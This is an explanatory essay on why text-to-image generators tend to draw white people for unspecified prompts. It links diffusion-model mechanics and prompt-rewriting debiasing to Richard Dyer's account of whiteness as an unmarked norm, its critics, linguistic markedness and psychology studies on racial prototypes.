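# Whiteness as the unmarked default in images, and what debiasing an image generator changes

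## How an image generator fills in what a request leaves out

Text-to-image generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. When the prompt is simply "a person", they mostly draw white people, and some developers have responded with software that adds other groups to the prompt. To tell whether this removes the default or only works around it, one has to know where in the system the details missing from the prompt come from.

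### Training on captioned pictures

A developer begins with a very large set of captioned pictures. Companies publish little about these sets. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the pictures and captions came from a mix of public and licensed sources. For the company's newest generator, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

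More is known about i1, a generator that a Princeton group released with its weights, code and data. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran most of the experiments in *i1* on 168 million pictures from twelve public datasets, and had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) write a paragraph describing each picture. Most developers now use machine-written captions of this kind. Web captions are often vague or wrong. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected that this caused generators to ignore or confuse words in the prompt, so OpenAI trained its own captioner.

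What the network learns from these pairs is how to remove noise. In the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced, and on which Stable Diffusion rests, the program compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in random noise. The network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error:

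‖ added noise − estimate(noisy grid, noise level, caption) ‖²

It repeats this over the whole collection, many times. Generators that work this way are diffusion models.

Race enters through the training pictures, since it appears nowhere in that expression. Suppose a thousand training pictures carry the caption "a firefighter at work", and viewers would call 800 of the people in them white. The caption doesn't indicate which sort of picture is under the noise, so a network that minimised the error perfectly would produce white firefighters about 80% of the time for that caption. Real networks only approximate this.

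### From prompt to numbers

A text encoder converts the caption, or later the user's prompt, into numbers the network can compute with. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("cube" may become "cu" and "be"), and computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token.

The best-known encoder is one half of CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training moved the two embeddings of each true pair closer together and moved those of the batch's mismatched pairs, just over a billion of them, further apart. As a result, captions and pictures share a single space, where a caption lies close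 to a picture that suits it and the angle between them measures how well they match. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a tomato, which CLIP reduces to 512 numbers that mean something only because other tomato pictures lie nearby. The word "person" also has a place in this space, and photographs of some people lie nearer to it than photographs of others.

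Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder. Later generators used larger language models, on the assumption that a richer encoding of the prompt gives a better picture. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. They replaced each word's embedding with an average of the same word's embeddings across unrelated sentences, keeping only its position in the prompt. Three recent generators still produced images of about the same quality and faithfulness to the prompt. The image network seems to take little from the encoder beyond which words occur and in what order. If that holds for prompts about people as it does for prompts about coloured cubes, the look of an unspecified person comes from the general meaning of the word "person" and from the image network's own training, and hardly at all from the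 encoder's processing of the sentence as a whole.

### Drawing one picture out of many

To make a picture, the program starts from a grid of random noise. The network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it. This cycle repeats 28 times in the version of Stable Diffusion that *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) studies, and 250 times in the i1 experiments. At each step the network uses the prompt's embedding, in many designs through layers called cross-attention. A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels. One prompt can yield a new face every time because different starting noise leads to a different picture.

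Many systems add guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence at each step. This makes pictures fit the prompt more closely and vary less, so a generator's output can be more lopsided than its training data.

An image generator fills in details the prompt omits gradually, as it removes noise from the picture. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read the generator's internal activity partway through and answer questions about the final picture, such as what colour the letter will be when the prompt is "capital letter a". Answers about details in the prompt were roughly as accurate at step 6 as at step 21, while answers about omitted details tended to improve as the noise cleared. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, but clothing, hair and colour became much easier to read later.

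Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for where in the network an image generator settles attributes that the prompt doesn't specify. They generated many images from general prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a classifier to label the gender, age or race in each result, and then tried to predict those labels from the activity of each layer. The best predictions came from self-attention layers, in which parts of the picture influence one another. Predictions from the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, were worse. Being able to predict a label from a layer doesn't prove that the layer produced the attribute, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network settles unspecified attributes within the emerging picture.

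### Shares of a distribution

The probability that a generator returns a particular image for a particular prompt is written p(image | prompt). Training shapes these probabilities, and the generator produces each new picture by drawing at random according to them.

The notation p(image | prompt) also applies to generators that do not use diffusion. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, each piece conditional on the ones before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), the company declined to name the method behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. Whatever the method, anyone with access to a generator can estimate features of this distribution by running the same prompt repeatedly and counting the results.

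The feature that matters here is the share of each perceived race. Perceived race is the label that a viewer or a classifier gives to a depicted face. A generated person has no ancestry or identity to check the label against, so there is nothing else for "race" to mean. For a label r:

share(r | prompt) = the sum of p(image | prompt) over all images that get the label r

The share of images assigned to each group depends on the labeller and the categories available. Zaleska and colleagues used a classifier with four options: white, Black, Asian and Indian. A different list would have produced different shares from the same images.

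One can also split the distribution in two:

p(image | prompt) = share(r | prompt) × p(image | prompt, r), where r is the image's label

The share determines how often a group appears, and the other factor, p(image | prompt, r), determines how its members look, including their clothes, expressions and the light on their skin. A developer can change the share without changing how the group's members look.

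### What a sentence can omit and a portrait cannot

The sentence "A firefighter stood at the door" reads as complete without mentioning the firefighter's race. A photorealistic portrait of the same firefighter has to give the face a particular skin tone and particular features. Viewers will usually infer a race from these, though they will find some faces ambiguous.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that texts and images leave out different things. A text need not mention where the light falls, what counts as breakfast, or which side of the car the steering wheel is on, but a picture of the scene may have to show all three. Some details are also easier to show than to describe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, observe that skin tones are hard to specify in words but easy to show with example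 images.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways to handle an ambiguous request, but neither lets a single realistic portrait leave race open. "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out" keeps the picture vague by giving up some realism, as with stick figures or blurring, or by showing people from behind. "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" returns a set of varied pictures that covers the possible readings of the request. They think the set is usually more workable, though someone has to decide which possibilities belong in it.

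So the generator has to fill the gap with what it learned in training. Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to fall back on correlations in their data. *A Friendly Face* (2023) likewise describes the model as having to "fill in the blanks" with whatever cultural knowledge it has picked up.

Some researchers treat the filling-in itself as the fault. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) defines "attribute hallucination" as any attribute in the image that the prompt does not imply, such as the maleness of a man drawn for "a doctor", and contrasts it with staying neutral. This definition is too broad for race in realistic portraits. No such portrait can be racially neutral, so every portrait of "a person" would count as a hallucination, whichever group it showed. It makes more sense to criticize the pattern across many pictures.

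### A firefighter, one hundred times

Suppose an image generator asked for "a firefighter" draws a white person 80% of the time, a Black person 10%, an Asian person 6% and an Indian person 4%. A hundred requests should produce about 80 white firefighters, though the count will usually vary between 72 and 88 by chance. Each picture shows a firefighter, as requested, so no single picture is a mistake.

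A user who asks for one picture learns almost nothing about each label's share of the generator's output. If 80% of the firefighters it produces are white, a user who asks for four pictures has a 41% chance of seeing four white firefighters (0.8⁴). If the four labels had equal shares, that chance would be 0.4%.

Whether 80 is too many depends on a target mix that has to come from outside the generator. Zaleska and colleagues measure bias as the distance between a generator's shares and a reference mix. They square the difference for each group, add up the squares and take the square root. The same hundred pictures from the imaginary generator score about 0.64 against an equal split among the four groups, and zero against a fire service whose staff happened to have the same 80–10–6–4 mix.

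The words a prompt does include also affect who is drawn. *A Friendly Face* compared prompts such as "a portrait of a threatening person" and "a portrait of a friendly person", which leave out the same demographic facts but may produce images of different people. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of 36 papers, distinguishes bias in how models depict occupations from bias in "default generation", where the prompt is something like "a person" or "a face". A count of the people drawn for "a firefighter" reflects both how the generator draws people in general and how it draws that job.

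### Where a developer can intervene

There are four places to act on the shares:

- Training data: change which captioned pictures the model learns from, or how much each one counts.
- Model weights: train the finished model further, so that the same prompt leads to different pictures.
- Prompt representation: leave the weights and the wording alone, and alter the numbers that stand for the prompt inside the system.
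- Prompt text: have a language model rewrite the request, for example by adding a word for race or gender, before the image model receives it.

Developers also rewrite prompts for a reason unrelated to race, which is that models trained on long captions do badly on short requests. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on long captions, it scored 0.17 on a benchmark of short prompts, and 0.73 once a language model had expanded those prompts into paragraphs. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to turn vague requests into detailed ones. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that also develops a basic prompt before the final image appears. In such systems, the language model may fill in the firefighter's race before the image model starts.

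What the user gets is then the product of two stages:

p(image | request) = the sum, over all possible rewrites, of p(rewrite | request) × p(image | rewrite)

Adding demographic words changes only p(rewrite | request). Offert and Phan accuse OpenAI of having fixed the user instead of the model. Suppose the rewriter leaves 25 of the hundred firefighter requests alone and adds "Black", "Asian" and "Indian" to 25 each, and the image model follows every added word. The user then sees about 20 white firefighters instead of 80. Sending "a firefighter" straight to the image model a hundred times would still produce 80.

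## Richard Dyer's account of whiteness as the unmarked norm

The language model in that example adds "Black", "Asian" and "Indian" to requests but never "white". Richard Dyer, a British film scholar, described the same pattern in human speech and pictures, first in "White", a 1988 essay in the film journal *Screen*, and then in his 1997 book *White* (reissued as Dyer, 2017). *The Dyer Straits of Whiteness*, a review of the book, ranks the essay among the first sustained studies of how whiteness can be everywhere and still go unnoticed.

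Dyer studies how white people depict white people. Most earlier scholarship on race and images had looked at depictions of everyone else, such as Black characters in the media or the "Orient" of colonial writing. In the book's first chapter, *The matter of whiteness* (Dyer, 1997), he calls the physical differences between races insignificant in themselves. He argues that the judgements people make from how someone looks, talks or even eats matter because they affect who gets a job or a house and who is listened to.

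### From "just people" to power

Dyer begins by observing that white people in the West will mention that a neighbour is Black or a colleague Chinese, often with friendly intent, but won't mention that a neighbour is white. He imagines a comedian telling a joke about a "bloke" who meets a "black geezer", and a television listing that mentions that a policeman's sidekick is black even though space is short. He takes his one real example from his own writing because he thinks it unfair to single out other writers. In an article on gay stereotypes, he had compared a "fashion queen" from the film *Irene* with a "black queen" from *Car Wash*, describing the first character by style but the second only by race. He also hadn't mentioned that everyone else in the article's pictures was white.

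One confession and a few invented examples are weak evidence for a claim about what all white people in the West do "all the time". But anyone can check the claim by collecting captions and counting how often they mention race.

If speakers attach race only to others, white people seem to have no race. "Other people are raced, we are just people," Dyer writes, where "raced" means seen and named as belonging to a race. White people fill Western films, newspapers, museums and advertisements, usually in the leading roles, but they appear there as members of other groups, such as women, workers, aristocrats or gay men, and not as members of a race.

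Dyer treats whiteness being everywhere and whiteness going unnoticed as linked, but one can change without the other. A television series could cut the white share of its cast from 90% to 50%, and its listings could still mention race only for cast members who aren't white.

Dyer argues that being seen as "just people" gives white people power because it lets them speak for everyone. A person seen as a member of a race can speak only for that race, while someone who seems to have no race also seems to have no racial interest. In his words, "The claim to power is the claim to speak for the commonality of humanity." He cites Peggy McIntosh, an American feminist scholar whose list of 46 everyday advantages of being white includes never being asked to speak for her whole racial group. In *Seeing the white*, a magazine article published the month before the book, Dyer (1997) gives the example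 of white academics who happily approve a course in Black history but are less happy to hear that the existing history course may cover only white history.

Seeming to have no race can't be enough to give someone the authority to speak for humanity. Dyer grants that class and gender make enormous differences to how much power a white person has, and an unemployed white farmhand is rarely given that authority. The argument works better if seeming to have no race is treated as a necessary condition for speaking on everyone's behalf, since poverty or sex can still prevent a white person from doing so.

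The last premise explains how the position lasts. White people who can't see that they are one group among others set standards of humanity that they are bound to meet and others are bound to miss, and Dyer thinks they mostly do so without malice. In the 1988 essay he had written that power now tends to pass as normal, where it might once have been presented as superior. In *The matter of whiteness* he says that white power renews itself whatever individuals intend, "overwhelmingly because it is not seen as whiteness, but as normal". If he is right, getting people to see whiteness should weaken that power, but if white advantage rests mainly on property, law or force, it could survive even if everyone were fully aware of it.

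The idea of whiteness as an unmarked norm goes back partly to philosophers who valued judgement from no particular standpoint. Dyer draws on the literary scholar David Lloyd, who finds in Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) an account of human development from particular, local sensations to a disinterested judgement that holds for anyone. Lloyd calls the person who completes this development a "subject without properties". In the colonial version, white Europeans had completed it, while non-white peoples had not and perhaps never would. Similarly, race scientists compared skulls, faces, posture and blood, but as far as Dyer can tell, they used white bodies mainly as the standard and took little interest in explaining them. He acknowledges that re-examining the sources might prove him wrong.

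This position is hard to hold in pictures, because a white man on a screen has to have a face and a body, so he can't be without properties. Dyer calls this a central instability in how whiteness appears in images. The firefighter example involves the same problem, since a portrait can't leave out the firefighter's race the way a sentence can. Whiteness goes unmarked in a picture because of how viewers interpret the face and what the accompanying words leave out.

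### Individuals and representatives

Scholars of race in film had often worked by listing stereotypes. Dyer soon found that he couldn't do this for white people. Many white characters are stereotyped by sex, class, nation or sexuality, but hardly ever by being white. He could think of a counterexample to any generalisation he tried. White heroines could be wicked as well as pure, and white heroes could be ordinary men like James Stewart or Tom Hanks as well as muscle-bound ones.

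He came to see this variety as itself the finding. Films and books show members of other groups as types, which helps keep them subordinate, while white people get what Dyer calls "the illusion of their own infinite variety". In *Seeing the white* he suggests that white people dislike hearing that they belong to a race because it undermines their belief that they owe their good jobs to being "splendid individuals".

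So one has to look for the norm in who drives the story, how people are filmed and lit, and whose point of view the audience shares, rather than in a list of white characters. For the 1988 essay, Dyer chose three films in which white and Black characters interact, because the contrast makes white habits easier to see. He also proposed a "commutation test", which *Richard Dyer's "White"*, a set of student notes on the essay, describes as imagining a Black actor in a white role and asking what no longer works.

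One of the three films is *Simba* (1955), a British drama set in Kenya during the Mau Mau uprising, the armed revolt against colonial rule. Its hero, Alan Howard, comes from England to his family's farm, learns that the rebels have murdered his brother, and stays. Dyer bases his reading on two consecutive scenes. In the first, white settlers meet to discuss the emergency, sitting in rows in a well-lit room with every speaker's face visible. Tempers rise, but they only talk, in complete English sentences. In the second, the Mau Mau meet outdoors at night. They stand in a ragged ring, mostly in shadow, and the light distorts their leader's face. The film doesn't translate their speech, much of the sound is shrieking, and the meeting centers on a ritual involving blood and the cutting of skin. The film then returns to daylight and the straight fences of a European farm.

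Dyer uses the two scenes to show that the film associates white with reason and order, and black with violence and chaos, even in the seating. The scenes also present the settlers as individuals and the Africans as representatives of a group. Viewers could say which settler held which opinion, but the other meeting leaves them with an impression of "the Mau Mau". The film does have one prominent African character with an inner conflict, Dr Karanja, who runs the local dispensary and comes to suspect that his father leads the rebels. But his story is about which side he belongs to, while Alan's includes grief, love and a change of mind. Karanja's story ends when he pleads with a crowd of Africans and they kill him.

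The white characters in *Simba* keep failing to achieve what they set out to do. Dyer concluded that the film endorses their values but casts doubt on whether those values work, so he did not see it as a simple advertisement for white rule.

A blogger who hated the film objects in *Simba* (2012) that neither camp is uniform. Some whites want to work with Africans, while others would shoot them without a second thought. Many Africans oppose the Mau Mau, and one fatally wounded servant fires the rocket that summons help for his employers. The range of white opinion fits Dyer's account, which predicts variety among whites. The servant is harder to explain. One can answer that he matters to the story only for his loyalty. But if rebels, loyalists, doctors and servants all count as representatives of their group, it is hard to say what would make a Black character count as an individual, and Dyer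 gives no test.

In most Westerns, Dyer notes, the worst danger comes from bad white men and not from Native Americans or Mexicans. He thinks this protects the image of white settlement, for two reasons. Making non-white characters the chief threat would credit them with as much will and skill as the hero. And a mixture of good and bad white men looks realistic, so the villain's wickedness reflects only on him. Costume designers often dressed these villains in black, and scriptwriters had them spend time in Mexican bars, which weakened the link between their wickedness and whiteness.

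In the firefighter example, this part of the account concerns how each group is depicted, not its share of the pictures. A generator could draw equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Indian firefighters and still give the white ones far more varied faces and moods than the others.

### The remedy: making whiteness strange

Dyer thinks white people hold their position because nobody sees them as white, so he argues that "whiteness needs to be made strange." At its simplest, this means calling a person white where one would have called a Black person Black. For example, the man from *Irene* would be described as a white fashion queen.

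Naming whiteness is only a start for Dyer, who spends most of the book tracing what is particular about it. He traces it partly to Christianity's idea of a spirit that lives in the body and masters it, and partly to racial theory and empire, which led Europeans to see themselves as people with the enterprise to organise the world. In a chapter on photography and film, he argues that their lighting conventions favour white skin. After following these arguments, a reader should find it harder to see a white cowboy alone on the plain as simply a man.

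Dyer chooses his terms by the same rule. He dislikes "non-white", which defines people by what they are not, but uses it because "black" leaves out too many people and "people of colour" implies that white is not a colour.

Dyer treated adding pictures of other groups as a separate remedy. He allowed that the multiculturalism of the 1990s may have opened real space for other voices, but he suspected that it could also serve as "a side-show for white people who look on with delight". These onlookers enjoy the differences without asking what everyone is supposed to differ from. He cited the critic Hazel Carby, who made a similar complaint about classrooms where white students read Black authors but the discussion turns to the white reader's response to a Black "other". Carby wanted everyone in the room, including white students, to recognise their own place in the racial order.

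Suppose a gallery hangs a hundred portraits, all of white sitters, under the title "White People". The title names whiteness, even though the gallery shows no one else. Now suppose a second gallery hangs portraits of fifty white sitters and fifty others, but its labels mention race only for the others. The second gallery shows a wider range of people but keeps the habit Dyer describes of leaving whiteness unnamed, so he would want the labels changed too.

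Dyer worried that writing about whiteness might give white people permission to focus on themselves again. It might encourage some to claim that they are victims too, or even to celebrate being white. *Seeing the white* insists that there is no parallel with Black studies, which set out to recognise lives that others had ignored. Dyer also worried about guilt, because people busy confessing how awful whites have been may never examine how images of whites work. A hostile reviewer in The Independent thought guilt had distorted Dyer's own arguments, including the one about lighting. Others have since raised similar concerns about self-absorption. A Coventry University website about dance and whiteness quotes the philosopher George Yancy, who warned in 2012 that white people examining whiteness can slide into narcissism and will miss things that people of colour see. The theorist Sara Ahmed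 has questioned whether declaring one's whiteness undoes anything.

The historian David Roediger and others drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. They argued that whiteness was only ever an alliance for holding power, and that white people should stop calling themselves white and find some other identity, perhaps a national one. Dyer respected the impulse but thought it was a mistake to assume that people could discard whiteness just because they had invented it. He points out that people invented all of human culture and live by it. He agreed that a world without racial thinking would be better, but doubted that people could achieve it by no longer using the word "white".

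### Invisible to whom?

In *Black Looks*, the critic bell hooks replied to Dyer's 1988 essay (hooks, 1992). She argued that whiteness has never been invisible to Black people. Enslaved people and, later, domestic servants watched white people closely because their own safety depended on it, and they passed on what they learned. White people could assume that nobody was watching because they had the power to punish anyone who looked back. In hooks's account, whiteness often appeared in Black life as terror rather than as something neutral, while white people assumed that everyone associated it with goodness.

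Dyer's book acknowledges much of this. He says that whiteness is invisible as a racial position "in white (which is to say dominant) discourse", and that white people seem not to be represented as white *to themselves*. He also quotes hooks, who says that white liberals believe racism will disappear once everybody agrees that we are all just people, and so become angry when Black people see them as white. With those qualifications, his first two premises still hold as claims about how white people see themselves.

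The objection still weakens other parts of Dyer's account. If Black viewers always saw white people as white, then whether whiteness is "unmarked" in a picture depends on who is looking at it. A Black user who types "a person" and receives four white faces may well see four white people. The novelty of Dyer's project was therefore also relative to the audience. *The Dyer Straits of Whiteness* traces interest in the subject back at least to James Baldwin and Ralph Ellison, and Dyer himself presented the new scholarship as an answer to calls from Black intellectuals.

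The novelist Toni Morrison made a parallel argument about American literature in *Playing in the Dark* (1992). She showed how much white American writers relied on Black characters to define their white ones, who seemed free and civilised in contrast to people who were enslaved and portrayed as wild. She also found the same naming habit in Hemingway's *To Have and Have Not*. Readers know that a man called Eddy is white, she observes, because nobody says so, while the narrator repeatedly identifies a Black crewman by his race.

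Morrison's method worried Dyer a little, although he had used something like it in 1988. A white critic who studies only books and films with Black characters is again using Black people to learn about himself, and may suggest that whiteness matters only when people who aren't white are present. So for the 1997 book he also looked at stories about white couples among white people. He went on to say that whiteness reproduces itself "in all texts all of the time". This is a sensible warning about where to look, but it is weak as a claim about the world because no text could ever count against it. The narrower claim about who gets a racial label doesn't have this problem.

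The sociologist Ruth Frankenberg's early work supported Dyer's account. For a 1993 book, she interviewed white American women, many of whom told her that they had no culture. One called herself a "Heinz 57 American" and found the identity formless. But in a 2001 essay, "The Mirage of an Unmarked Whiteness", Frankenberg disputed the claim that whiteness is generally unmarked. She argued that the closer one looks at the unmarked norm, the more it resembles a mirage, or even a white delusion. White people have loudly named their whiteness in many times and places, and it goes unstated only where their dominance is secure.

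Dyer's own history supports her. He writes that few white people hesitated to call themselves white before the middle of the twentieth century. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), a fiercely anti-slavery novel, is full of remarks on the character of the white race, and characters in Tarzan films discussed the hero's racial superiority until the 1950s. In those years of slavery, empire and segregation, white people named their race freely and ruled a large part of the world. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that white power lasts overwhelmingly because nobody sees it as white.

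Dyer could reply that the Victorians named whiteness to praise it, while he wants to name it to show its limits. That seems right, but if the kind of naming is what matters, putting the word "white" into a sentence, a caption or a prompt may achieve very little by itself.

The last limit is geographical. Nearly all of Dyer's evidence comes from British and American films, European painting and writing in English, and he keeps his claims to the West. Even there, he wonders whether he is really describing the whiteness of the English and other North Europeans, which Southern or Eastern Europeans might not recognise as theirs. He notes that the Irish, Latins and Jews have been less securely white than others. In Brazil, until quite recently, advocates of racial mixing hoped it would make the population whiter, which made whiteness an openly stated goal. Companies now offer the same image generator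 in London, Lagos and Seoul. If it produces a white face for the prompt "a person", viewers in London may not remark on it, while viewers in Lagos or Seoul may see a foreigner.

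## Four things "default" can mean

Someone who says that white is an image generator's default may have any of several complaints in mind. White people may turn up most often, or go unnamed while everyone else gets a label, or count as the most typical people, or have the lighting set for their skin. Dyer's account covers all four, and a developer could fix one and leave the rest as they were, so they need separate names:

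- The statistical default is the group that appears most often when the prompt names none.
- The unmarked category is the group that goes unnamed while others are named.
- The prototype is the group whose members people treat as the best examples of "a person".
- The aesthetic norm is the group around whose looks people set lighting, colour and standards of beauty.

### Cases where they separate

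In a town where 95% of people are white, the newspaper might still mention everyone's race, running "White baker wins prize" next to "Black baker opens second shop". White people would be the statistical default in its photographs by a huge margin, but the paper would have no unmarked category. In apartheid South Africa, white people ran the country without being the majority or an unmarked category. They were roughly a fifth of the population or less, and the government put "whites only" signs on benches and beaches.

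A generator might draw white, Black, Asian and Indian people equally often for "a person", yet have learned from captions that read "a man waiting for a bus" when the man is white and "a Black man waiting for a bus" when he is Black. This generator has no statistical default, but white is still the unmarked category in its training captions. A user could not discover this by only counting faces in its images.

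A clothing catalogue might hire three models from each of those four groups and print captions that describe only the clothes. Pale skin would still be its aesthetic norm if the photographer set the lights and exposure for the palest model and never adjusted them, so that the darkest faces lost their detail in shadow.

A prototype can differ from a statistical default. Chickens far outnumber any other bird, but few people would offer a chicken as a good example of a bird. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others, and that they confirm more quickly that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is.

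### Where "unmarked" comes from

The Russian linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy developed the idea of markedness around 1930 to describe speech sounds. The consonants d and t differ mainly in that the speaker's vocal cords vibrate for d. Trubetzkoy treated this vibration as a mark that t lacks. German doesn't allow the contrast at the end of a word, so speakers use the unmarked t for both sounds, and *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound the same. This closely resembles an image generator drawing a white face for "a person", though the resemblance doesn't show that the causes are alike.

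Trubetzkoy's friend Roman Jakobson extended the idea from sounds to meanings. One of his examples was the Russian word *oslitsa*, meaning a female donkey. The plain word *osël* covers donkeys of either sex, but if someone asks whether an animal is an *oslitsa* and hears "no, an *osël*", the answer means it is male. The unmarked word has a general use, which leaves sex open, and a narrow use, which means male. "Lion" and "lioness" work the same way in English.

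If Dyer is right, "person", like *osël*, has both a general and a narrow sense. It can mean anybody, or it can mean a white person, as when Hemingway's readers conclude that Eddy is white because nobody says otherwise. The narrow sense is easy to deny, since anyone who says "person" can claim to have meant people of every race.

Jakobson told Trubetzkoy early on that the idea would matter for the study of culture as well as language. Linda Waugh, a linguist who had written a book with Jakobson, set out the general theory in a 1982 article. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) cite her in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* for their definition, in which one category needs no signal and speakers emphasise the others by contrast. They cite the American sociologist Wayne Brekhus for the extension to social groups.

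Brekhus (1998), in *Sociology of the unmarked*, complained that American sociologists paid most of their attention to unusual or politically charged parts of life and neglected the unmarked rest. His entry on Rutgers University's *All Alumni* page describes marked identities as socially "specialized" and unmarked ones as socially "generic". Everyday speech has many examples. Macrae (2018), in *Taken for Granted*, a review of a book by the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, points out that people say "working mom" but not "working dad", and "disabled toilets" but not "able-bodied toilets".

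Unmarked groups are often also the bigger ones, which makes the two ideas easy to confuse. Brekhus writes that the unmarked makes up the vast majority of social life. This suggests an innocent explanation for part of the habit Dyer describes, since speakers mention whatever a listener wouldn't have guessed. In a town that is 95% white, "a Black baker" gives a reader more information than "a white baker" does. The linguist Martin Haspelmath argued in 2006 that his colleagues used "markedness" in a dozen senses, and that frequency could often replace it. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because English speakers used "man" for people in general for centuries even though women are about half of humanity.

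Statisticians pick an unmarked category on purpose. An economist who compares incomes across groups might give each group a variable that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. For each person, those variables add up to 1, so an equation that also has a constant term has no unique solution unless the economist drops one of them. According to Crooked Timber's *Unmarked categories* (2020), the standard choice is to drop the unmarked group, and the result for every other group then measures its difference from that one. Suppose average incomes are $50,000 for white people, $40,000 for Black people and $55,000 for Asian people. If the economist drops the white variable, the results are −10,000 for Black people and +5,000 for Asian people, which presents being Black as a shortfall. Dropping the Black variable instead describes the same incomes without that shortfall, as +10,000 for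 white people and +15,000 for Asian people.

One can test for an unmarked category by collecting captioned pictures and working out, for each group, how often the caption mentions race:

naming rate(r) = captions that mention race ÷ all captions, counting only pictures of people labelled r

White is no longer the unmarked category when its naming rate matches everyone else's. The rates can match at 100%, as in the town's newspaper, or at zero, as in the catalogue. Dyer wanted people to name whiteness, so he would prefer the newspaper. When the rates are all zero, the narrow use of "person" might continue, because readers could still assume that an unlabelled baker is white. One could check for this by showing readers the captions without the pictures and asking them to describe the people. The check doesn't work in the 95%-white town, because "white" is a good guess there anyway.

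### The best example of an American

Psychologists have studied the prototype most closely for the category "American". In *American = White?*, Devos and Banaji (2005) report six studies of how strongly people associate African, Asian and white Americans with that category. Their participants strongly endorsed egalitarian principles. But when 135 students rated each group from 1 ("not at all American") to 7 ("absolutely American"), they rated white Americans highest, Black Americans second and Asian Americans third. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, which describes this study, notes that the students were told to think only of US citizens who were born and lived in the country. The groups therefore did not differ in citizenship, country of birth or country of residence.

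Devos and Banaji also used the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort pictures or words with two keys as fast as they can. If they sort faster when white faces share a key with American symbols than when Asian faces do, the researchers infer that the first association is stronger. According to Raw Story's *Admit it*, the association was stronger for white faces even though participants knew that every face belonged to a US citizen. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), which adapted these tests for AI models, reports that human participants also paired American symbols more easily with the names of white Europeans than with the names of African or Asian Americans. Knowing that most Americans are white can't explain this result, because the Europeans weren't American.

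In two of the studies, participants described a minority group as more American than white people, but their reaction times when sorting showed the reverse. Asian American participants shared the association between "American" and white, but African American participants didn't. A group can also be the prototype without being admired. Participants named treating all groups equally as one of the main marks of an American, but rated white Americans lower on it than Asian or African Americans.

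Neither the students' ratings nor a later survey of 1,811 people depends on the Implicit Association Test, which critics argue predicts behaviour poorly. The survey, reported in *Do You See What I See?*, found a strong association between seeing a photographed face as white and recognising the person as American. *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates* (2025) reports that an implicit stereotype of white people as American and Asian people as foreign predicted anti-immigrant voting on 18 ballot measures. That study compared counties, so it can't show that the people who held the stereotype cast the votes.

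A bigger difficulty is that "American" and "person" are different categories. *When does activating diversity alleviate, when does it increase intergroup bias?* reports an experiment where US participants judged how typical their own group and others were. They gave Americans an average score of 71 and other groups 33 when the frame was North America, but 35 and 57 when it was the whole world. The prototype changed with the category, so white people could be the prototype of an American without being the prototype of a human being.

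*Picture a scientist* uses a method that can handle broader categories. Twenty participants saw pairs of faces and repeatedly picked the one that looked more like a scientist, a hero, a genius or a person, and the researchers averaged the chosen faces for each category. Viewers perceived the averaged scientist face as white, male and socially inept. White people would no longer be the prototype of "a person" if the averaged "person" faces stopped leaning white and people rated members of every group as equally good examples of a person.

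Wolfe and Caliskan put a similar question to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. They showed it standard portraits and asked whether each person was an American. It answered yes for 97% of the white people, 68% of the Black people, 61% of the Latino people and 3% of the Asian people. Equal rates would show that this prototype was gone, at least for that question.

### A race for something without a face

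If white is the prototype, people might attribute whiteness even to something that has no body. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026), in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, tested this with software. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*. In the first, 459 US adults, divided equally among white, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino participants, chose a racial or ethnic group for each of six technologies, including AI in general, chatbots and self-driving cars. On average, they chose white for 72% of the technologies. The researchers compared this with a benchmark of 50%, which is demanding because participants had six options to choose from.

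A list of races can prompt people to pick one, so in the next study another 465 adults typed their own answers. They gave a race to 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were white, which is about 53% of all answers (0.75 × 0.71). The list seems to have inflated the first result, but most of the effect remained without it. The pattern held regardless of the participant's own race. In a further study with a "no race" button, participants who still chose a race were more likely to choose white.

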